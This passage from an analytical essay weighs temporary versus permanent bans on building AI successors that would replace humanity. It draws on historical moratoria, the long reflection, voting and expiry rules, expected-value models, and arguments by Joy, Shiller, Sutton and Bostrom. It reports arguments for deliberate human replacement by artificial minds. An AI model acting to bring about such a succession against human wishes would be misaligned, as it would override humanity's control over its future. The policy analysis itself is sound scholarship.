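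The nuclear test ban is a fairly weak example of a temporary halt becoming permanent. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States soon followed. The 1963 treaty, signed after that moratorium had failed, banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. It lasted partly because countries could keep developing nuclear weapons under it.

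Many countries have banned human cloning and heritable gene editing, and they may never lift these bans. The moral objections to both are strong, and few people would gain much from either. AI successors might attract equally strong objections, but the expected gains would be enormous.

By this count, four halts lasted and three ended. Someone picked these seven cases to illustrate a point, but even if they were a random sample, the true share of halts that last could be anywhere from about 29 to 81 percent, using a 90 percent range. Cloning and gene editing are also hardly independent cases, and the test ban could be counted either way. Because changing one or two cases would reverse the majority, the record can't support a numerical forecast for AI, though it does show that both outcomes happen.

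The cases also suggest that whether a halt becomes permanent depends on who runs it and what they have to settle before it ends. The biologists who stopped their work in 1974 wanted to start again, and the question they had to settle was narrow enough to answer with laboratory rules. In Germany, the people who gained influence during the pause wanted the plants closed for good. A halt on AI successors could resemble either case.

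### What would end the proposed halts

The longest halt anyone has seriously proposed is the long reflection, a period of moral inquiry before any irreversible step, which Toby Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill have promoted. Ord guesses that it would be worth spending centuries or more on. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, or perhaps a reflection lasting a million years. He compares it to the time, at least a few minutes, that a person should spend thinking before choosing a career.

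MacAskill's argument essentially weighs risk against delay. Even a million years of reflection would lose few of the reachable galaxies, so the background risk during the delay matters more. With a 10 percent risk from building AI successors, 10,000 years of reflection would be worthwhile only if the background risk averaged less than about one in 95,000 a year. This is why both philosophers put safety first.

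The long reflection would delay handing the future over to AI successors, because that step might be irreversible. It would not necessarily delay advanced AI, since MacAskill imagines AI systems that supply moral arguments while people keep the final judgement.

Nobody has specified exactly when the long reflection would end. MacAskill hopes that well-informed people would converge on an answer, or at least on a compromise. Ord would let it end once people were confident enough in only the broad shape of the goal. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, asks why people who could sustain a collective philosophy project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

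Robin Hanson argues in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* that a temporary halt might become permanent. Many individually harmless choices add up within decades to changes that are impractical to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. People living under it would get used to a static world and come to see it as proper. If ending the halt required a strong consensus, any small group with a veto could keep it going forever.

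A veto can greatly prolong a halt that most governments want to end. Suppose that 50 governments review the halt every year and that each independently has a 90 percent chance of agreeing to end it. If ending it requires unanimity, the average wait is about 194 years. With all 193 members of the United Nations, it is about 680 million years, although a simple majority would almost certainly end the halt at the first vote. Real governments influence one another, and a majority can put pressure on holdouts, so the true wait would be much shorter. But a milder voting rule can also preserve a halt for decades. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from 1986 and to reconsider the suspension by 1990. Lifting it requires a three-quarters majority, which the whaling countries have never won. Japan left the commission and resumed commercial whaling in 2019,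 but countries under a world government would not have the option to leave.

The forum post *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* accepts that an endless reflection is a worrying possibility but considers it better than AI destroying humanity or economic pressure gradually stripping out human values. It adds that most of human history was extremely static by modern standards, so people may be well suited to a static society. One commenter raises the more practical problem that AI will probably arrive within a century or two, so a reflection that takes many centuries may be too slow for its conclusions to matter.

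Waiting might also make the condition for ending the halt harder to meet. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that limits on physical progress could damage people's ability to reason and to improve their morals. A society that stopped testing its ideas in practice might get steadily worse at answering the question the halt was meant to resolve.

*The Long (Self-)Correction* gives a different reason to wait. It holds that humans are currently too flawed to build powerful AI, partly because they are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy and don't realise how bad they are. Correcting these flaws would take a long time and might never succeed, in which case the halt would never end. People who misjudge their own competence would also have trouble telling when they had become competent.

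MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one option among several. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he describes the broader goal as a society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He suggests that such a society should keep a wide variety of futures possible and have structures that are hard to overturn. If one of those structures were a halt on AI successors, making it hard to overturn could rule out some of the futures the society was supposed to keep possible.

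Current proposals to halt AI are more concrete about what to forbid than about when to allow it again. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no expiry date. By Bostrom's account, they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses who could help the world through the transition to superintelligence. If engineers made the changes in embryos, the team would need at least two decades to grow up. Many countries already forbid that kind of engineering, and those bans, if they last, could keep the AI halt from ending.

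The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition with two conditions for lifting it. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* lists them as broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

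These conditions give the halt a purpose, which a treaty with no end condition lacks. But the statement leaves open how many scientists make a consensus and who would count them. The public could withhold its support for reasons unrelated to safety, such as job losses. The signatories ask only that governments not lift the ban before both conditions hold, which doesn't commit anyone to lifting it afterwards.

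| Kind of halt | What would end it | Latest end date |
|---|---|---|
| A developer uses up its lead | A competitor catches up | None, but probably within months |
| The US and China suspend large training runs | The agreed period runs out | Set in advance |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | None |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | A new decision, perhaps with help from enhanced humans | None |
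| Long reflection | Enough agreement about what is valuable | None |

The second row gives Bostrom's suggestion for two countries that are nearly level in AI development. Inspectors could check that the largest AI centres were idle while both sides worked on critical safety problems.

### Expiry dates and risk thresholds

If a halt has an expiry date, a deadlock over extending it ends the halt instead of prolonging it. This stops a minority from keeping the halt in place by blocking agreement, and stops a government that always prefers to build next year from delaying forever, provided that extending the halt takes real effort.

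Renewing a temporary halt can become routine. Since 2015, a clause in the US Congress's yearly spending laws has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of heritable embryo editing. The clause lapses unless Congress renews it, and Congress has kept renewing it.

Supporters of a strict ban can reply that a halt which ends too easily gives no protection. The amount of protection depends on how often the halt lapses by accident. In Binder's example, the best wait for a society with a 10 percent building risk is 23 years. Suppose the halt needs a yearly vote to continue, and someone builds immediately if a vote fails. The next table compares this halt with one that has no expiry date and is certain to hold for 23 years, but may then never end. The last column gives the chance of never ending at which the two are equally good, if never building is worth nothing.

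| Chance that each yearly vote fails | Chance of a great future | Equally good chance of never ending |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7 percent | 0 |
| 5 percent | 95.2 percent | 1.6 percent |
| 20 percent | 93.0 percent | 3.9 percent |
| 50 percent | 91.6 percent | 5.4 percent |

Even a halt with a 50 percent chance of lapsing each year is better than building at once, which gives a 90 percent chance. If the votes fail 5 percent of the time, a society should prefer them to a halt with no expiry date if that halt has more than a 1.6 percent chance of becoming permanent.

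The reply is much stronger when building is more dangerous. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait is 39 years, and holding yearly votes that each have a 5 percent chance of ending the halt by accident lowers the chance of a great future from 95 to 82 percent. A society should then choose the votes only if the halt would otherwise have more than a 14 percent chance of becoming permanent. Voting less often would help, since there would be fewer chances to end the halt by accident. Bostrom adds that people may become less willing to pause again if they conclude that an early pause was pointless.

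Governments could tie the end of the halt to its purpose by publishing a risk threshold. For example, they could commit in advance to allow building once independent teams estimated the risk at below 1 percent. Bostrom thinks such rules may in theory be better than an outright ban, but that it would be hard to define the criteria precisely enough. Ending the halt after a fixed number of years of searching without finding a new serious flaw would leave less room for argument.

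The halt would also need a deadline, in case the risk never fell below the threshold. At the deadline, governments would have to choose openly whether to raise the threshold, extend the halt for a fixed period, or give up AI successors for good. To extend it, they would have to name the progress they still expected, and at the next vote they could check whether it had happened.

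## Whether never building AI successors is coherent or attractive

Governments that reach such a deadline and decide never to build AI successors still have to choose what to forbid. A ban could cover far more than the machines that would replace humanity, and how much of the future it rules out depends largely on how broad it is.

### What people would give up

A ban on replacement would forbid only artificial minds that take over from humanity. People could still build superintelligent machines and use them to cure diseases and settle other galaxies, as long as humans stayed in charge. On the total view, the ban might sacrifice very little value. But one mistake could turn a superintelligence under human control into a successor, so building the superintelligence carries much of the risk that motivates the ban.

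A ban on all superintelligence would avoid that danger and leave people with narrower tools. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes allowing AI systems that are autonomous, general or highly intelligent, and perhaps systems that are two of these, but never all three. Programs that predict protein shapes and self-driving cars would both be legal. Distant galaxies might be out of reach, though, because the probes Armstrong and Sandberg describe have to run an industrial programme without human help.

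The broadest ban would also cover all digital minds, including uploads, which are human minds copied onto computers. A ban on superintelligence that allowed uploads could be hard to maintain, because an upload might think a thousand times faster than a person and make a million copies of itself. People also disagree about whether uploads would be humans or successors. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wrote in Wired (2000) that a downloaded mind's existence would probably not be human in any sense we understand, and that our humanity might well be lost along the way.

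| What the ban covers | What people could still do | Loss on the total view |
|---|---|---|
| Successors that replace humanity | Use superintelligence under human control, live as uploads, settle galaxies | Possibly very small |
| All superintelligence | Use narrower AI, and perhaps live as uploads | Depends on whether people can settle space without it |
| All superintelligence and all digital minds | Live as biological humans, on Earth or beyond | Nearly everything, if digital lives count equally |

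Each of these bans, if it lasts, leaves AI successors unbuilt for good, so each is a form of permanent relinquishment.

### When never building is the best choice

Let a be the value of a future without successors, as a fraction of V, the value of a good future with them. If a failed launch is worth nothing, building is better than never building when

1 − r > a.

If humanity could achieve 99 percent as much without successors (a = 0.99), people should build them only if they can get the risk of building below 1 percent. If a = 0.5, they should build them at any risk below 50 percent.

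Some failures could be worse than nothing, for example if they filled the galaxies with suffering. Let s be how far below zero the average failure falls, in units of V. If nine failures in ten leave an empty universe and the tenth is ten times as bad as a good future is good, s is 1. Building is now better when

1 − r − rs > a,

or equivalently when r is below (1 − a)/(1 + s). The table gives the highest risk at which people should ever build.

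| Value of a future without successors (a) | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 9 | s = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 percent | 0.5 percent | 0.1 percent | 0.01 percent |
| 0.5 | 50 percent | 25 percent | 5 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Close to zero | Almost 100 percent | 50 percent | 10 percent | 1 percent |

Never building is the best choice only if the risk stays above the limit in the table for as long as waiting is worthwhile. A high risk today is not enough, because safety work may lower it. The condition is much more plausible when s is large. With a = 0.5 and s = 99, people who have reduced the risk to 1 percent and can't reduce it further should still refuse to build.

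Even then, they could choose not to build and leave the question open. A permanent ban is useful mainly as protection against the bad judgement of others. Suppose a is 0.97 and the risk seems stuck at 5 percent, so that building is worth 0.95, which is 0.02 less than not building. If there is a 10 percent chance that somebody eventually finds a way to cut the risk to 0.1 percent, keeping the option is worth 0.1 × (0.999 − 0.97) = 0.0029. A permanent ban is better only if there is more than about a one in seven chance that later generations would otherwise build at a risk of 5 percent and lose the 0.02.

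### Choosing one catastrophe to avoid another

By Bostrom's definition, a permanent ban is itself an existential catastrophe if it takes away enough of the future. A ban that leaves people with 99 percent of what they could have achieved doesn't qualify, one that leaves them with half probably does, and one that leaves them with a trillionth certainly does. Someone who holds the total view, and thinks that a is tiny and s is zero, can't coherently support a permanent ban as a way of avoiding existential catastrophe, because the ban would be a certain catastrophe and the one it is meant to prevent is only possible.

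The incoherence disappears if s is large, because some existential catastrophes can then be far worse than others. A person may reasonably prefer certain stagnation to a small chance of a universe full of misery. Someone following Bostrom's maxim "Minimize existential risk!" couldn't act on that preference, because the maxim gives both outcomes the same weight.

Whether a permanent ban counts as a catastrophe also depends on whether catastrophe is defined as a loss of potential or of expected value, a question Greaves raises. Suppose a is 0.5 and the risk of building stays at 60 percent. A permanent ban puts half of the best attainable future out of reach, which looks like a catastrophic loss of potential. But it raises expected value from 0.4 to 0.5, so it is a gain under a definition based on expected value.

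A person who rejects the total view may not see stagnation as a catastrophe. The forum post *Existential risk is badly named* recommends discussing extinction separately from stagnation, because many more moral theories treat extinction as a disaster than treat stagnation as one. Parents who want their grandchildren to live good lives have strong reason to fear extinction, but may not mind if humanity never leaves the solar system.

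### How much a human future is worth

Dividing Bostrom's 2003 figure of 10^13 biological lives per second of delay by his figure of 10^29 digital lives gives one estimate of a, 10^-16. His unrounded figures per star, 10^10 people and 10^25 minds, give 10^-15. On either estimate, people should build AI successors at almost any risk short of certain failure, unless failure could be worse than nothing.

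There are good reasons not to use this ratio. It applies only to the broadest ban, because it compares biological people with digital minds in general, some of which could be uploaded humans. A ban on replacement that allowed uploads would keep the larger number possible, so a could be close to 1. The smaller number also assumes that biological humans settle the whole supercluster, which may be impossible without superintelligence. The larger number assumes that software can be conscious.

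The biggest problem is that the ratio measures value by the number of lives. If value instead grows with the tenth root of that number, a rises from 10^-16 to about 2.5 percent. Bostrom considers views on which part of what is good, such as diversity, stops increasing even as the population keeps growing. He replies that his conclusion needs only some significant component of the good to keep increasing. If half of all value grows with population and a human civilisation could achieve the other half in full, a is about 0.5. For a to reach 0.99, biological humans on a few planets would have to be able to achieve 99 percent of everything worth having, which is a much stronger claim. Many people may believe something like that about love, art and friendship, but it is very different from the total view.

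The value of a human future also depends on how long it lasts. At a constant background risk of 0.1 percent a year, it would last 1,000 years on average. If successors would have flourished for a billion years, a is at most one in a million, even if a human year is as valuable as a year under the successors. At the natural extinction rate of one in 870,000 a year, a is still only about one in 1,150. For a to be 0.99, the background risk would have to average no more than about one in 50 billion a year. So defenders of never building who care about the long term need a way to make the world extraordinarily safe without superintelligence.

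### The case for saying no

Joy argued from experience rather than expected value. A career spent trying to build reliable software had taught him that engineers overestimate their ability to design things. He recalled his grandmother, a nurse who distrusted the overuse of antibiotics, and imagined she would have found it very arrogant to design a "replacement species" when people have so much trouble managing themselves.

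Joy's main historical example was the atomic bomb. Robert Oppenheimer's team began work because it feared Hitler would get the bomb first, but it continued after Germany surrendered. Before the first test, the physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Joy says they went ahead after a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. Edward Teller, who made the original calculation, said he later ruled out ignition entirely. Joy agreed with the physicist Freeman Dyson that the United States dropped the bomb because nobody had the courage or foresight to refuse.

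Joy concluded that the only realistic alternative was "relinquishment", meaning limits on the development of technologies that are too dangerous. The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy quotes the passage in its summary of his essay. Joy's precedent was the 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal report, which proposed that countries hand over their nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The United States took a version of the proposal to the United Nations, which never adopted it, and the arms race followed.

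Two replies appeared within months. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, argued that these technologies are inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000) called Joy's idea of relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring people who had already thought hard about the dangers. If Kurzweil is right, a ban would fail, but people who wanted one could still be right about what would be best. Neither reply refutes Joy's point about overconfident engineers, but that point supports a long wait at least as well as a permanent ban, unless engineers never improve.

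Yampolskiy believes that no one can guarantee a superintelligence will stay safe forever. He has compared such a guarantee to a perpetual motion machine, because the system would have to get through every upgrade and every new situation without a single fatal error. He and Tamlyn Hunt titled an essay *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, a game in which one pull of the trigger carries a one-in-six risk. If the risk from building a successor could never fall below one in six, and failure were worth nothing, never building would be best as long as a human future was worth more than five-sixths as much as a good successor future. A permanent ban has a similar problem to the one Yampolskiy describes, because it would have to survive every change of government and every new invention without a single fatal breach.

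Other writers defend human life as it is. One has described a future in which, for more than 10,000 years, nobody develops general AI, extends life much beyond a century or uploads a mind, and asked why people can't simply accept it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen held that people have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when they could replace it with something more valuable, which might support this attitude. Someone who feels that way about humanity won't trade it for successors at any ratio. In the model, their a is at least 1, so they should never build successors, even if the risk is zero.

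A ban on AI successors can't by itself keep humanity as it is for millions of years. The genus *Homo* is only about two million years old, and over a similar period the people living under the ban would evolve into something else. To prevent that, they would have to control their own heredity, using the kind of technology that many defenders of unaltered human life want to avoid.

### People alive now, and people who would suffer

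The person-affecting view seems to favour building successors because they could save existing people from old age, but this reason weakens as ordinary medicine improves. Bostrom's figures are 40 more years of life without a launch and 1,400 after a successful one, so the ratio a is about 0.03. If medicine cut the death rate by 90 percent, a would rise to about 0.29, and if it extended lives as much as superintelligence could, a would be 1. Never launching would then be best, unless life after a launch was better in other ways. Bostrom points out that even if people stopped dying altogether, they might still do best to launch eventually, provided that life would be much better afterwards, they were somewhat impatient, and safety work kept succeeding.

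Existing people also care about more than the length of their lives. One critic told Bostrom that they want to live in a world they understand. They might not understand a world run by superintelligent machines, even if it gave them excellent health. Not everyone who could gain from a launch wants to take the gamble, either. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom writes as a 58-year-old who fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, and he finds arguments for accelerating AI abhorrent in the present circumstances.

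But the gain could also be much larger than 1,400 years. In 2003 Bostrom thought it unreasonable to assign less than about a 1 percent chance that some people then alive would survive long enough to share in the settlement of space, where they might live for billions of subjective years. A 1 percent chance of a billion years is an expected 10 million years, which reduces *a* to four in a million. He conceded that nobody knows how valuable the extra years would be, since people with vast fortunes today aren't dramatically happier than people of modest means.

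Suffering-focused ethicists, who give priority to preventing suffering over creating happiness, have a different reason to refuse to build AI successors. If each star powers 10^25 minds and one in a million is miserable, each star has 10^19 miserable minds, about a hundred million times the number of humans who have ever lived. Because a successful launch could lead to this outcome, a very safe launch might not reassure them. On the strictest version of their view, no amount of happiness elsewhere makes up for this suffering.

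It doesn't follow that they should want a permanent ban. Humans and animals already suffer on a large scale, and good successors might be able to end that. Whether a ban would reduce total suffering depends on how much suffering the successors would create and how much they would prevent, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either. Anyone who relies on a large s should also explain why the worst outcomes are likely enough to make it large. Relying on the mere possibility of those outcomes would lead to the problem of fanaticism again.

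### The case for succession

Some people think that refusing to build successors would be a tragedy. Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. His 2003 paper gives a longer-term reason that doesn't apply only to utilitarians. Someone who values relationships, noble character and the appreciation of beauty more than pleasure should still regard an empty universe as an enormous loss, as long as they don't give a life less weight because many others exist or because it comes later.

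Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, goes further and argues that people should engineer their own extinction. He assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds with any morally relevant trait, including consciousness, love and artistic insight. He also assumes that they can fairly easily leave out human failings such as cruelty, bias and the decay of old age. His argument then runs as follows:

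1. It is wrong to make future generations much worse off for a comparatively small benefit to ourselves, even if our choice determines who those generations will be.
2. If so, we also have strong reason to make future generations much better off when it costs us comparatively little.
3. Resources are limited, and artificial minds could get much more well-being out of them than humans can.
4. So once such minds are possible, humanity should gradually make way for them.

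Most people accept the first step in the case of climate change. The argument depends mostly on the second, which Shiller can find no good way to separate from the first. The view that harming is worse than failing to help doesn't separate them, because different choices bring different people into existence, so no particular person is better or worse off. We can only compare one future with another, and a reason to avoid the worse future is also a reason to choose the better one. He adds that almost every major policy does some harm in the far future, so people who counted only harms could hardly do anything.

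Shiller's thesis is milder than it sounds. He rules out force and suicide, and imagines each human generation being smaller than the last, with artificial descendants to keep the final one company. He leaves open whether people who refused would be wrong to do so, and says a right to reproductive autonomy may allow them to have children as before. He answers the objection that perfect lives would lack depth by saying that designers could give artificial minds limits and obstacles too.

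Shiller assumes that designers can easily leave out human vices, which Joy's experience with software led him to doubt. In the model, this assumption sets r close to zero from the start, so Shiller's argument gives no guidance about when building is safe enough. The second step of his argument also applies only if the sacrifice is small, and people who care deeply about the survival of humanity will deny that it is. Shiller calls their attachment understandable but finds no weighty justification for it. Cohen's principle is one candidate for such a justification.

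The third step may also exaggerate the conflict over resources. Leaving the Milky Way to humans would deprive the successors of only one of about 20 billion reachable galaxies, no more than they would lose to cosmic expansion if people delayed building them by three months. Even on the total view, human extinction would add almost nothing if the successors could settle all the other galaxies. This arrangement works only if the successors honor it, and ensuring that they would is part of the safety problem.

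Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks succession is coming whether people want it or not. In talks and interviews he has argued that no single authority runs the world, that researchers will discover how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will eventually gain the most power. He suggests that people could think of the new minds as their offspring and take pride in them. Joy had already denied that robots would be our children in any sense. A critic can also accept Sutton's forecast but reject his attitude, since gaining power wouldn't make the new minds' rule good. And supporters of a permanent ban hope to change his first premise, that no single authority runs the world.

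### Whether a ban could last forever

A permanent ban has to last for as long as anyone can build successors. If it has a 1 percent chance of failing in each century, it has a 37 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years (0.99^100) and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting 100,000 years. For a 90 percent chance of lasting a billion years, its chance of failing in each century could be at most about one in 95 million.

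Critics of a long pause argue that it would get harder to enforce as AI got cheaper to train. One estimate of the brain's computing power implies that about 10^24 operations, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023, should eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. A study of image-recognition software found that better algorithms halved the computation needed about every nine months. At that rate, and with hardware also getting cheaper, the cost of a $1 million project would fall to $1,000 in under six years. If a ban ended all research on algorithms, cheaper hardware alone would take about 25 years to cut the cost that much. Making computers eleven times as expensive would delay this by only another seven to ten years.

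The cost of building an AI successor can't fall forever, but the human brain runs on about 12 watts, so the lowest possible cost may be well within a private person's means. If so, the ban would have to cover ordinary devices and the exchange of scientific ideas as well as large data centres. Enforcing it would take something like the scheme Bostrom imagined for a world of cheap and devastating technologies, where everybody would wear a collar with cameras and microphones monitored by computers and officials. The critics therefore argue that a ban would require either stopping science in general or having the authorities watch everyone.

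Supporters of a ban reply that enforcement can improve too. The ban could start fairly weak, while only a few large projects can train advanced systems, and get stronger later. Narrow AI could help inspectors check compliance, and governments could promote protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Only certain lines of research would have to slow down. This may well work for decades. Over thousands of years, though, inspectors would have to stay ahead the whole time, because a single successful attempt to build a successor would defeat the ban.

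A ban could last if its chance of failure shrank over time. If that chance is 1 percent in the first century and halves every century after that, the ban has a 98 percent chance of lasting forever. A world government that became more firmly established with time might achieve this. But the surveillance that secures the ban also affects the value of life under it. If a police state reduced a from 0.99 to 0.5, the highest acceptable risk from building successors would rise from 1 percent to 50 percent, which would remove most of the reason for the ban.

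### When a ban breaks

If a ban on building AI successors is broken, the resulting launch may be worse than a planned one. Bostrom warns that a pause could drive the work into secret programmes, or to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative countries. Whoever defies a ban may also accept more risk than is best for humanity, as a government that fears for its own survival does in Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*.

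Suppose that the ban eventually fails with probability F, and that whoever then builds successors faces a risk of r_b. A planned launch carries a lower risk, r. If the ban fails early in the life of the universe, and failed launches are worth nothing, trying for a permanent ban is better than a planned launch when

(1 − F) a + F (1 − r_b) > 1 − r.

In a case that favours the ban, a = 0.99, and the risk is 5 percent for the planned launch and 30 percent if the ban breaks. A ban certain to hold would be worth 0.99, compared with 0.95 for the planned launch. But the ban is the better choice only if its chance of ever failing is below 14 percent. If it has a 1 percent chance of failing each century, its cumulative chance of failure exceeds that limit within 1,500 years.

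People who fear futures worse than nothing would gain more from a ban that holds, but they would also lose more if it broke. Suppose s is 9, a human future is worth 0.6 and the planned launch is worth 0.5. A ban that was certain to hold would again be better than the planned launch. But a launch after the ban broke would be worth −2, so the ban would be better only if the chance of such a launch were below 4 percent.

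A ban that eventually breaks could still be worthwhile as a delay. If building today carries a 30 percent risk, and the ban holds for 10,000 years before a launch with a 10 percent risk, the delay lowers the total risk as long as the background risk averages less than about one in 40,000 a year. But someone must make building safer during the ban, and a society that expects never to build has little reason to fund that research. It would be wise to fund it anyway, as insurance, even though a partial advance in safety could tempt a selfish government to break the ban.
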